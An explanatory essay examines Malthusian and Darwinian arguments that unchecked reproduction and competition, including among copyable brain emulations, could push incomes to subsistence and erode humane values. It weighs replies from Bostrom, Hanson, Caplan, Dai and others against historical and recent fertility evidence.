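# Would selection for fitness destroy humanist values? The Malthusian and Darwinian arguments about the long-term future

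## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

The Malthusian and Darwinian arguments about the long-term future concern what would happen to human values if reproduction and competition continued for a very long time without anyone steering them. The Malthusian argument is that a population able to grow faster than its resources grows until those resources can barely support it. The Darwinian argument is that, over many generations, the kinds of people (or other minds) that leave the most descendants come to make up nearly all of the population. Some writers conclude from the two together that anyone who spends time or wealth on kindness, art or play would become rare, since rivals would spend the same resources on reproducing. In a darker version, war, murder or execution would also have to keep the crowded population down.

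### Malthus: population and its checks

The English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus first published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. In the 1807 edition, he estimated that an unchecked human population doubles every twenty-five years, which is growth of about 2.8% a year, or sixteenfold in a century. He thought the food supply could at best grow by the same amount in each period. A population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow such a food supply, so something has to hold population back.

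Subsistence is the income at which a population can just maintain its numbers. A Malthusian equilibrium is the state in which population has grown until average income is no higher than subsistence. If a pond's owner adds the same amount of food each day, the fish multiply and each gets less, until deaths match births. Malthus described how a country reaches this state. In his example, food that supported eleven million people must now feed eleven and a half million. Each person gets less, wages fall because there are more labourers than work, and the price of food rises. Couples put off marriage and population growth stalls. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to cultivate new land and manure the old, until food per head returns to its earlier level. Then the restraints on population loosen and the cycle begins again.

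Malthus divided everything that limits population into two kinds of check. A preventive check lowers births, as when a couple wait to marry until they can afford a home. A positive check raises deaths ("positive" implies no approval), as when a winter fever kills more people in damp and crowded houses. His positive checks include epidemics, wars, plague and famine, but also unhealthy work, bad nursing of children and large towns.

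### Darwin: fitness, heredity and selection

In October 1838 Charles Darwin read Malthus "for amusement". It struck him at once that in a struggle for existence favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones to perish. He recalled in his *Autobiography* that he had "at last got a theory by which to work". Malthus had explained why only some of those born can leave offspring, and Darwin asked which of them would.

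Fitness in this sense is the rate at which a type of agent leaves copies or descendants, compared with its rivals. It has nothing to do with health or merit, and it depends on the surroundings. In a lawn mown every week, dandelions that flower below the blade set seed and tall ones don't, though tall ones may do better in long grass. Heredity is the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble others, as tall parents tend to have tall children. Selection is the change that follows when types differ in fitness and their offspring inherit the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes the standard statement of the conditions, by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. Darwin used wolves as an illustration. Long-legged wolves catch more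 prey, starve less often and leave long-legged cubs, so after enough generations most wolves have long legs.

None of those conditions requires genes. An explanation by selection requires that offspring resemble their parents, but the resemblance can have any cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) traces this point to Darwin, who thought that words in a language compete in this way. Cultural selection is the spread of some habits and ideas at the expense of others. A home cook, for example, tries dozens of recipes, drops the fussy and bland ones, and makes a few repeatedly. Culture also passes between people who are not parent and child, and the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* notes that it changes faster when it does.

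Selection can work through copying alone, without birth or teaching. If a firm copies whichever program does its accounts best and deletes the others, that program spreads. Most of the modern literature focuses on uploads, which are hypothetical software emulations of human brains that could be copied like any other file.

### The modern versions

The economist Robin Hanson, who calls uploads "ems", has developed the argument since the 1990s. On *The Jim Rutt Show*, a podcast, he described factories making ems as fast as they can, until there are so many that wages fall to near subsistence, the level at which most humans in history have lived. Hanson regards present wealth as an interlude, which he called "the dreamtime" in a 2009 essay. Looking back on that essay in *dreamtime drift*, he repeated that our distant ancestors lived closer to subsistence and behaved more adaptively than we do,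 and that our distant descendants will too. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) wrote that descendants who evolve for long enough will know directly and abstractly that they "simply value more descendants". He applies this to both biological and artificial descendants, under any form of government. Where a state decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are good at winning the state's favour.

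In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) pointed out that much of what gives life meaning is activity that people enjoy for its own sake, such as humour, love, games, dancing, friendship and science. A taste for these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help anyone in the future, so they might be lost. Bostrom sketched two scenarios, one in which minds gradually outsource their own faculties until nobody conscious remains, and one in which life is unending drudgery.

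"Humanist values" here covers both concern for the welfare, freedom and lives of others, as when someone sits up with a sick neighbour, and activities enjoyed for their own sake, such as singing in an unpaid choir. Bostrom's term "eudaemonic agent" is narrower. It means a conscious agent that spends part of its resources on things worth having for themselves, so a solitary aesthete who cares for nobody would qualify. Selection could affect concern for others and activities like music differently. Evidence that cooperation improves fitness would give some reason to expect kindness to survive, but little reason to expect the same of music.

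The rival type is the fitness-maximising agent, which behaves as if its only aim were to leave as many lasting descendants or copies as possible, whether or not it has that aim. Very few people come close. Bostrom remarks that a man who wanted the greatest number of offspring would donate as much as he could to sperm banks, and most men have no interest in doing so. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. The desires that evolution gave us no longer maximise the number of our descendants, because the world has changed faster than we have evolved.

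### The argument as numbered premises

1. Resources are finite, so economic growth eventually ends.
2. Reproduction then fills the available room, until average income is down to subsistence.
3. Agents still differ in type, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates.
4. Humane conduct costs some reproduction.
5. Nobody stops the process.
6. Therefore humane values become rare.

Even a small reproductive disadvantage can make humane agents rare, given enough time. In biology, the selection coefficient, *s*, is one type's proportional disadvantage against another per generation. If *s* is 0.01, the humane type leaves 99 descendants for every 100 that an equal number of its rivals leave. After *n* generations, the ratio of humane agents to the others is (1 − *s*)ⁿ times its starting value. This factor is 0.37 after a hundred generations and less than 0.01 after five hundred. Five hundred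 generations is well over ten thousand years for humans, but might be only a year or two for software that can copy itself in an afternoon.

Premises 3 to 5 are enough to make a humane type's share of the population decline, even in a rich and growing world, because the type only has to grow more slowly than the rest. The Malthusian premises make the decline absolute. Once the total is fixed, a type with a falling share also falls in number, and it has no surplus to support its generosity. Bostrom separates the same two outcomes as two senses of being "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while holding an ever smaller part of the world's wealth. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because of what the rest of those resources could have been used for. A reader who cares mainly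 that humane people continue to exist will find the second outcome much less alarming than the first.

There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion, because the arithmetic assumes that *s* stays the same however rare the humane type becomes. In nature it often does not. The *Natural Selection* entry describes cases in which each of two types spreads when it is rarer, so the population settles at a stable mixture of both. If kindness worked this way, perhaps because trustworthy agents are in great demand when they are rare, it would decline to some level and then stop. For the conclusion to follow, premise 4 has to mean that humane conduct reduces reproduction even when hardly anyone practises it.

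### The separate claim about killing

The claim that killing will hold numbers down does not follow from the six lines above. A population of constant size has as many deaths as births, but both rates can be high or low. In such a population, the average life lasts 25 years if there are 40 births a year per thousand people, and 80 years if there are 12.5. Either population could be at subsistence. Malthus recognized this, writing that the preventive and positive checks "must vary inversely as each other", meaning that mortality is small where people restrain births. He called restraint from marriage "undoubtedly the least evil" that his principle could produce, provided it did not lead to vice. Bostrom quotes a line from the 1803 edition in which Malthus says that our prospects are "far from being entirely disheartening".

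Someone who predicts killing therefore also has to show that births will not fall far enough and that the extra deaths will come from violence. Hunger, disease and overwork would balance births and deaths just as well.

### Why past progress is weak reassurance

Bostrom calls one obvious response to the argument the "Panglossian view", after Dr Pangloss, who insists in Voltaire's *Candide* that all is for the best. On this view, evolution has led from tiny, unconscious life forms to creatures with language, reason and hospitals, and this record is good grounds for expecting evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, to keep leading in desirable directions. Bostrom objects that the past progress may have been luck, and that even if it was close to inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue.

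The charge of luck rests on what Bostrom calls an observation selection effect, in which the evidence is filtered by the need for someone to be there to collect it. Suppose that life arises on a thousand planets and dies out early on 999 of them. Anyone who looks back over a long run of success must be on the remaining planet, and sees what an observer would see if life nearly always flourished. We should expect the same record whether life usually flourishes or usually dies out, so the record cannot favour the hopeful hypothesis. Bostrom allows that a much closer study of the details of evolutionary history might overcome this effect, but he does not attempt one.

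However, the filter covers only what had to happen for observers to exist. People were already asking about their origins in 1700, and they would have kept asking even if life spans and incomes had never risen since. So the gains of the last three centuries still count as evidence, and Bostrom has to answer them with his other objection, that a good trend can end. He attributes these gains to economies outgrowing populations because humans reproduce slowly and do not much want to reproduce faster, and both of those conditions could change.

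### A possibility, and how likely

Bostrom argues that this outcome is possible, but his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen". He says we have no strong reason for or against assuming that the bad course is the default, and he aims to replace confidence with agnosticism. Hanson calls the outcome likely, given enough further evolution. Discussions of the topic often present the two together, but an objection to Hanson's prediction may not apply to Bostrom's weaker claim.

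The most careful general term is "evolutionary future", which comes from Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines it as a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Competition alone does not make a future evolutionary. For example, a society that makes its businesses compete for customers because it wants cheap goods has chosen that competition. A compromise does not count either, even if it leaves every party a little dissatisfied. Assadi explained in an interview for the podcast *Hear This Idea* that the relevant choice is the one people would make beforehand, since whoever lives in the resulting world will quite probably approve of it.

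Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations, and larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. Nobody decided on this change for humanity, and nobody could have with Stone Age technology. Assadi offers this as a plausible reading of the evidence and admits that no first-hand accounts survive from reluctant early farmers. The example supports the idea that competition can remake a way of life against most people's wishes, but it isn't evidence that competition removes concern for others, since farmers have kept plenty of it.

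### Which premise each reply denies

Premise 1, that growth ends, is hard to deny, although one can argue that the end is far off. If the laws of nature are fixed, there is presumably a minimum amount of energy needed to cool a room or grow a meal, and technology cannot reduce it further. Premise 2, that population grows until it reaches the limit that resources allow, is more disputed. Richer people have had fewer children, and those who think this trend will last expect population to level off while people still live well above subsistence. Bostrom replies that the trend is a disequilibrium, because a preference for small families is the kind of trait that selection removes. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post written in answer to Hanson, starts a list of six ways in which humanity might stay above subsistence. It also warns readers to keep asking whether they have thought of all the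 ways a far-future outcome could fail to happen before they call it inevitable.

Other critics dispute premise 3, that types keep varying and passing on their traits. Digital minds could use error-correcting codes to make their copies exact, and Assadi suggests that AI systems whose goals never changed might preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely. Others doubt that the premise applies to culture. In 1999 Lewontin himself, with Joseph Fracchia, denied that culture has any true counterpart to reproduction and natural selection. If that is right, or if values spread mostly by persuasion, a kind teacher with no children may influence a society's values more than a cruel parent with nine. Hanson replies that a habit will eventually lose support and decline if it spreads while the people and practices behind it fail to reproduce.

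The argument depends mostly on premise 4, that humane conduct reduces reproduction. Given how fitness is defined, "the fitter type spreads" is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't establish whether the fitter type is the callous one. Those who think humane agents can compete say that trust and cooperation help reproduction at least as much as they hinder it, or that art and wit advertise qualities that allies and mates look for. Hanson concedes in a postscript that there may be some equilibrium in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, but doubts it would be easy to maintain.

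Assadi names three conditions, any one of which might be enough to defeat premise 5, that nobody stops the process. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among many powers could do the same by agreement. The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, meaning that technology lets a group hold what it has without matching its rivals' strength, so a humane community could fall behind and still survive. Bostrom thinks that only a singleton would be enough, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top level, which may or may not be a government.

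Someone can also accept all five premises and the conclusion and still not mind. Assadi's definition allows this, since an unchosen future need not be bad. Those who do mind fear what the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls "value erosion", the loss of most of the future's potential value through competitive pressure.

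## Why might living standards fall back to subsistence?

Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* puts recent growth at about 3% a year for the world economy and just over 1% for population, so income per head was rising by roughly 2% a year. People who expect a return to subsistence think this gap will close. They argue that economic growth has to slow when matter and energy run short, while population growth need not slow until people are too poor to raise more children.

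### How a surplus disappears

In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter of what became his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark builds the Malthusian model from three assumptions: births rise as people get richer, deaths fall as people get richer, and people get poorer as their numbers grow. The model depends most on the last assumption, which holds because land is fixed. A peasant alone on fifty acres does best to let cattle fend for themselves and slaughter a few now and then. With a second worker he can keep milk cows, with several more he can plough and harvest grain, and with a crowd he can grow vegetables and weed by hand. Each additional worker raises total output by less than the one before, so output per person falls.

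Wherever a population starts, its income ends at subsistence, the level at which births equal deaths. Above that level, births exceed deaths, so the population grows and average income falls until no surplus is left. Below it, deaths exceed births, so the population shrinks and income recovers.

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) expresses this argument algebraically. Income per worker is *y* = (*AX*/*L*)ᵅ, where *A* is the level of technology, *X* the amount of land, *L* the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1 that is larger where land matters more to production. Each person spends a fixed share γ of income on children, and a surviving child costs ρ, so each person has γ*y*/ρ children. (For simplicity, every child has one parent.) The population is constant when that number is one, which happens when income is ρ/γ. Technology and land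 do not appear in this expression, so they affect the size of the population but have no lasting effect on living standards.

For example, suppose α is ½, people spend a quarter of their income on children, and raising a child takes 25 bushels of grain. Subsistence income is then 100 bushels. Now suppose a hundred workers live at that level and someone invents a plough that doubles their harvest.

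| Generation | Workers | Income each (bushels) | Surviving children each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Inventors | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Children | 200 | 141 | 1.41 |
| Grandchildren | 283 | 119 | 1.19 |
| Third generation | 336 | 109 | 1.09 |
| Fourth generation | 367 | 104 | 1.04 |
| Eventually | 400 | 100 | 1.00 |

In the end four hundred people live exactly as the original hundred did. (The population quadruples, although the plough only doubled the harvest, because the additional workers grow food too.)

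### Why subsistence need not mean hunger

Subsistence here means the income at which population is stable, which can be well above starvation. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so its people were at subsistence both times. The poorest labourers earned the equivalent of eighteen pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and nine in 1650, though two pounds would have kept a man fit for work. As Clark puts it, "Subsistence for one society was extinction for others." According to *The Malthusian Trap*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, Malthus allowed in his second edition that the subsistence level varied between countries.

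Customs about marriage and children explain part of the variation. Where couples marry late, the population stops growing at a higher income. The death rate also matters. In Clark's model, violence, filth and failed harvests raise the survivors' material income by increasing deaths, while peace, cleanliness and public granaries lower it. *The determinants of income in a Malthusian equilibrium* (2023), which adds an industrial sector to the model, finds that equilibrium income depends on more than the death rate, but confirms that better farming does not change that income.

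Clark lists charity among the Malthusian "vices" and selfishness among the "virtues" because he is counting only material income per person. He argues, for example, that English poor relief raised the birth rate and lowered wages because it went especially to people with children. This is a reason to expect charity to make a society poorer, but not to expect charitable people to have fewer descendants than selfish ones. The Malthusian model alone therefore does not show that scarcity would lead to the loss of humane values.

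Income falls further when some families have more children than others and pass this habit on. If a few families in the hundred-bushel society spend half of their income on children instead of a quarter, they can replace themselves on 50 bushels. While income is still 100, they have twice as many children as their neighbours. As they multiply, income drops below 100 and the neighbours begin to die out. If their children keep the habit, income falls to 50 bushels and only the large families remain. Late marriage can therefore hold a whole country above hunger for centuries, but not indefinitely if some families consistently marry early and their children do the same. Income then falls to the lowest level at which any type of family that passes on its habits can replace itself.

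### The arithmetic of endless growth

Farming is limited by the amount of land available. Descendants who could travel between the stars would have far more room, but if they kept multiplying at a steady rate, their population would still outgrow the resources they could reach.

A population that grows by 1% a year for 10,000 years multiplies by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Suppose that ships leave Earth in all directions at the speed of light, the fastest speed possible. After *t* years they have reached everything within *t* light years of Earth, a sphere whose volume is proportional to *t*³. After 10,000 years the sphere is 10¹² times as large as it was after one year, so its growth falls short of the population's by a factor of more than 10³¹. Bostrom makes the same comparison in a footnote, noting that new resources arrive at a rate proportional to *t*², as the sphere's surface grows.

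In year *t* the sphere's volume grows by a fraction 3/*t*, which is 1% in year 300 and 0.03% in year 10,000. Any population growing at a constant rate will therefore eventually grow faster than the sphere, even if the sphere expands at the greatest possible speed. A population growing at 1% a year would start to get more crowded after three centuries, and one growing at 0.1% a year after three thousand years.

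Hanson applies similar arithmetic to the economy. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calculates that an income that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, while the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms to produce it. In *Limits to growth* (2009), quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he uses the present rate, at which the world economy doubles every fifteen years. After 10,000 years at that rate, he calculates, each atom within a million light years would have to support an economy equal to 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. The writer Holden Karnofsky gets a similar result from more cautious figures in *This Can't Go On*, where he calculates that 2% growth for 8,200 years would require several of today's world economies per atom.

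One objection is that economic value isn't made of atoms. A good joke can amuse a billion people without using more matter than if it amused ten. Almost everybody finds the idea of a whole economy's worth of value per atom absurd, but a shared intuition doesn't show where the physical limits are, as a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Karnofsky's essay pointed out. Hanson himself once wrote that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. He has since replied that he can't prove what future physics will allow and is giving his best estimate from current physics.

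The objection is stronger against a limit on value than against a limit on population. Every mind needs some matter and energy to run, however much it values its experiences. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so if a population of eight billion grew by 1% a year, its bodies alone would need every atom in the galaxy after about 7,400 years. Smaller minds would only delay this limit. People could have plenty of music and stories, which cost almost nothing to copy, and still be unable to afford room for a third child.

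This shows that population growth must stop, but not that poverty will stop it. People might instead choose to have two children each. Whether today's low birth rates could last is a separate dispute.

### Were pre-industrial societies Malthusian?

Clark thinks the model describes every human society until about 1800. Women can bear twelve or more children, yet he estimates that world population grew only from about 100,000 in 130,000 BC to 770 million in 1800. That is an average of 2.005 surviving children per woman. Something was limiting population, but slow growth doesn't show that it was poverty, because epidemics or customs could have the same effect at any income.

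More specifically, the Malthusian argument predicts that better technology makes a country crowded without making it rich. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Since a large population might itself produce inventions, they needed a measure of technology that did not depend on population. They used the number of years since each region took up farming, which reflects, among other things, how many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication lived there. In 1500, a region with 1% more years of farming had a population about 1.3% denser and an income only 0.16% higher. A region with 1% more productive land had a population 0.58% denser and an income 0.04% higher. The effects on density were clear, but they could not distinguish either effect on income from zero.

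The income data cover only 31 countries in 1500, and fewer for the earlier dates. With so few countries, the effect of farming history on income could be as high as 0.4% and still be "not distinguishable from zero". Even that would be about a third of the effect on population density, so the evidence supports the prediction that most of the gain went into larger populations, but it is too limited to show that all of it did.

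The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and Clark rejects them. They show income in western Europe more than doubling between AD 1 and 1820, which should not happen in a Malthusian economy. In *The Malthus delusion* (2008), the economic historian Karl Gunnar Persson objected that Clark was dismissing careful measurements because they clashed with the model's logic, and called his Malthusianism "at times more evangelical than empirical and analytical". The complaint is fair, because if incomes that rise over centuries count as bad data, no evidence about incomes could count against the theory. Ashraf and Galor can use Maddison's figures and still get a Malthusian result because they mostly compare countries at a single date, so a rise shared by all of them would not show up.

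England has unusually good long records of wages and population. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) follows both from 1250 to 1870. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. This matches the model very closely, but the pull back towards subsistence was weak. A doubling of real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half of its loss. By contrast, in the invented society with the plough, more than half of the gain in income is gone after one generation. The paper concludes that even modest technical progress could keep wages several times higher than in other periods for centuries.

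The historian Bret Devereaux emphasizes this slowness in *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), a post on his blog ACOUP. The post responds to readers who insist that good government in Rome can't have mattered, because a better-run society would soon have had more people who were just as miserable. Devereaux grants that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises given unlimited time. But farming is at most about 20,000 years old, reached Britain only 6,500 years ago, and was still spreading onto new land when industrialization began. World population never levelled off during that time. New techniques, trade, mills and draught animals kept creating what he calls "headroom", and a plague, an invasion or another invention generally arrived before population growth had used it up.

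Devereaux adds that many comforts have little effect on births and deaths, so population growth need not use them up. Two families may each eat 3,000 calories a day, but one has a tiled roof, plenty of pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while the other lives in a mud hut and walks to a well. If we measured their living standards only in grain, we would count them as equally poor.

Devereaux is right about any particular century of Roman history, but his argument is much weaker against a forecast about the next million years. A delay of a few centuries hardly matters over that period, and the room to live above subsistence came from new land and new techniques, which cannot keep arriving forever if growth has physical limits. So the historical evidence gives fair support to the Malthusian mechanism, but also shows that people can live well for a very long time before it returns them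 to subsistence.

### The dream time

Hanson expects our descendants to regard the present as a "dreamtime". In *This is the Dream Time*, he uses the word for the short period in which wealth has grown faster than population and people are rich enough to act on "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values". "Dreamtime" is an English name for an Aboriginal idea of a sacred time that established a society's values and laws. False beliefs are less dangerous to rich people than to a subsistence farmer, who may lose a child after misjudging the planting season.

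Hanson gives several reasons why our behaviour has drifted so far from what would maximise descendants. Our surroundings now change too quickly for evolved habits to fit them. Advertisers and professional storytellers are far more persuasive than anyone our ancestors met. He also thinks humans evolved to spend more on allies and reputation when times are good, because few other investments would last until the next bad year. He counts charity, medicine, morals and patriotism as part of this spending, which the long prosperity of the industrial era has encouraged. But some groups, such as the Hutterites and the Mormons, grow much faster than their neighbours. Hanson argues that unless strong central controls prevent it, groups like these will eventually grow faster than the economy and bring average income back down.

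He calls all of this delusion, but only some of it rests on false beliefs. Someone who pays for a useless treatment because she thinks it works might change her mind if she learned more. But if she sends money to strangers because she cares what happens to them, she has made no mistake that better information would correct, even if she has fewer descendants as a result.

If Hanson is right that generosity is partly a habit of good times, people would become less generous as soon as they got poorer, even without selection. He may be wrong, since in the essay he offers the idea as a plausible story about human evolution and doesn't test it. Fifteen years later, in *dreamtime drift*, he wrote that he had let the subject of delusions distract him and had not thought much about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

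### Why copying would lower wages

Bostrom points out that uploads would not have to wait fifteen years or so for their offspring to mature, because a copy is an adult as soon as it starts running. An upload population might double in days or less.

Suppose a firm will pay $50 an hour for the work of an upload who is a skilled accountant, and the computer that runs her costs $1 an hour. Anyone free to copy her can earn $49 an hour by running a second copy, who needs no training. The copies compete for work, and because adding another is profitable as long as the wage is above $1, the wage falls to about $1. If computers become scarce, their rent rises and the wage stops falling at this higher rent, with the difference going to the computers' owners. A biological accountant who competes for the same work also gets $1 an hour, which is too little for her to live on.

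Most uploads' hatred of being copied would do little to keep wages up, because copies of one willing accountant could fill the whole profession. A taste for large families needs many generations to spread through a biological population, whereas the few uploads willing to multiply could become the majority within months. Rapid economic growth would not keep wages up either, because the number of workers would grow along with the economy. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson guessed that an economy of uploads might double every month, compared with every fifteen years at present.

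A government might respond by guaranteeing every upload an income. Bostrom objects that such a programme would very quickly go bankrupt if the government also permitted unlimited copying, however fast the economy grew. Suppose the government can afford a million times the first week's bill, and the number of claimants doubles every week. The money runs out after 20 weeks, or after 26 if revenue also doubles every month. In practice it might take longer, because claimants could not double that fast unless somebody built the computers for them. The guarantee fails because each new copy brings a new claim. A government could avoid this by paying only the uploads who already exist, or by making anyone who creates a copy provide for it first, but somebody would have to enforce these legal limits on the gains from reproduction.

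This calculation applies only if someone creates an upload, which nobody has done. If uploads could be copied cheaply and without restriction, ordinary supply and demand would drive wages down. Bostrom and Hanson both treat limits on copying as the main thing that could prevent this.

### Six ways to stay above subsistence

The computer engineer Wei Dai collected possible exceptions in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*. A singleton could limit population everywhere, or, if defense is easier than attack, nations or even families could limit it within their own borders. Economic growth might have no limit, perhaps because people learn to move into new universes. Ideas might spread by persuading people to put their effort into spreading ideas instead of raising children. Disease, war or natural disaster might also keep the population low enough for the survivors to live comfortably.

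Dai's most original suggestion is that competition might put overpopulated nations at a disadvantage. A nation's power depends on the right mix of people and machines. A nation that spends too much on raising people and too little on building machines falls behind, so it must control its population or lose to a rival that does. In peacetime the same machines could make consumer goods, and the average citizen would live well. This reply accepts that the fittest type wins but disputes which type that is. It is much more convincing for biological humans than for uploads, because an upload is both a worker and a machine, so making more people and building more machines would no longer be alternatives.

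Hanson replied in the comments that his claims are mostly about median rather than average income. Strong defences might keep some nations rich, but the median would still be low if most of the world's people lived elsewhere. He responded to the point about ideas that distract people from having children by asking why having children can't be a good way to spread ideas. He dismissed the point about machines without rebutting it, telling Dai to learn more growth theory.

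Hanson's forecast is about median income, which can fall to subsistence while average income stays above it. Suppose that one person has half of the world's income and everybody else lives at subsistence. Hanson's forecast would be correct, but Dai remarked that this one person could preserve much of nature single-handed. He or she could also endow orchestras and hospitals. Even if the median falls to subsistence, a small minority with most of the wealth might keep many humane activities going.

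### Staying rich while outnumbered

Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university as Hanson, describes how a family might join that minority. In *Good News About Subsistence*, his 2009 reply to Hanson, he agrees that endless doubling of a flesh-and-blood population would eventually lower income per head. He adds that this may be a long way off, since population and income have so far risen together. In the meantime, he suggests that anyone who worries about other people's large families can have fewer children and put the savings in a trust for those children. He recommends that the trust hold land, capital and anything else that gains value as the population rises.

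A landowning family that stays the same size gets richer as the population grows, even while wages elsewhere fall. If it owns a thousandth of the land, it gets a thousandth of the rent, and total rent rises as more people compete for the same land. Clark estimates that property brought in as much as half of all income in settled farming societies. Clark even argues that the English aristocracy's luxury made labourers little or no poorer in the long run, because sharing the rents with them would only have increased their number.

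Caplan concedes that such families will be "increasingly outnumbered", but they need not die out as long as they replace themselves. This outcome is the milder of Bostrom's two kinds of defeat, in which humane people survive but have a shrinking share of the world.

Property owners could still become poor in two ways. First, they could lose their property to taxes, revolution or invasion at any time in the long period the argument covers, while the majority without property grows larger and poorer. Second, selection continues within the family. If some heirs want six children and others want two, and the preference is heritable, the descendants of the first group soon outnumber the rest and have to divide the estate into smaller and smaller pieces. A trust could prevent this by paying each branch of the family a fixed sum regardless of its size, so that only the branches that grew large would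 become poor.

Caplan also warns that "subsistence" need not mean misery. When room is scarce, children become extremely expensive relative to everything else, so the average couple can afford only two. Books, films and virtual worlds may be nearly free, and anyone willing to have one fewer child could buy an enormous amount of fun with the savings. On this view, people in the crowded future are short of money because they care much more about children than we do, and nobody is forcing them to slave. This corrects the picture of universal misery, but it doesn't prevent selection against people who choose the fun, because they leave fewer descendants each generation.

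By 2011 the two economists nearly agreed, and Caplan summarized their shared view on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". (The economist Julian Simon held that growing populations make people richer.) They expected intelligent machines to be cheap and almost perfect substitutes for human workers, so wages would fall to subsistence for both. But biological humans would consume far more than subsistence, because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have only their wages.

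The remaining disagreement was mostly about whom to count. Hanson said a tiny fraction of future humans might keep a high standard of living, but most creatures recognisably descended from us would be near subsistence. He counts ems as our descendants, while Caplan calls them machines. Since ems would have human minds, several of Caplan's readers thought his optimistic view depended on not caring about most of the population.

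Other readers pointed out that many people own no land or capital. A wage that just keeps a computer running would probably not feed a person, let alone cover soaring rents. The humans in Caplan's scenario get rich because they own land or capital, so people with only their labour could be worse off than the robots.

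## Do falling birth rates refute the prediction?

In the Malthusian model, people raise more children as they get richer. In the modern world they have mostly raised fewer, and the richest countries have had some of the smallest families. If this continues, premise 2, that reproduction fills the available room, will be false.

### The latest figures

Demographers usually measure fertility as the number of children a woman would have if today's birth rates applied throughout her life. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself where nearly every child survives, and slightly more where child deaths are common. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. About 68% of people live in countries with rates below 2.1, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026). China, South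 Korea, Singapore and Ukraine have rates below one.

In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that global fertility is probably now below replacement, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. They expect population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026) reports that they put the peak at 9 billion people, against the UN's 10.3 billion, and that they found fertility still trending down in 219 countries and territories and clearly levelling off in none.

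Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also found that most of the recent decline has come from outside the rich countries, and from women with less money and schooling. Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Europe now has a higher birth rate than Thailand, and Tokyo a higher one than Mexico City. This makes the objection stronger than it was when only rich countries had small families, because it is now much harder for a Malthusian to argue that poverty would bring large families back, or that growth elsewhere would make up for the missing births.

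Low fertility has also lasted. According to *Replacement Fertility* (2024), Japan's fertility fell below replacement in 1974, but its population did not start shrinking until 2012 because there were still many young adults to have children. Fertility has not recovered in the about two generations since 1974. The United Nations now gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

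### Restraint that removes itself

Those who expect birth rates to rise again answer that these figures are averages. If people who want many children tend to pass that desire on to them, more people will have it in each generation, and the average should eventually rise.

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, took this view in *The Next Million Years* (1952). When the book came out, Time's *Science* page explained that he compared people to the molecules of a gas, which are unpredictable individually but regular in large numbers. He thought people's dominant property was a tendency to multiply up to the limit of their food. According to The Spectator's review, *A Depressing World* (1952), he thought that if the birth rate fell in western Europe, unrestrained growth elsewhere would make up the difference.

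A critic, General Osborn, replied that people would plan their families sensibly if they had the means. In *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, Darwin (1953) imagined a cheap contraceptive pill for everybody, several years before one went on sale. He argued that people who refused the pill would tend to have larger families. Since most children adopt their parents' creed, the pill's most conspicuous effect would be to strengthen any religion that forbade it.

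He also expected a slower change in human instincts. Before contraception, sexual desire was enough to produce the next generation, whether or not people wanted children. Once people can have sex without having children, the wish for children matters much more, and those who feel it most strongly will leave the most descendants. He imagined them feeling "It is time for me to have another child", however many they already had. The change would be painless and almost unnoticed. If the wish became as strong as the sexual instinct is today, it would destroy any prospect of general prosperity, though he thought a smaller change more likely.

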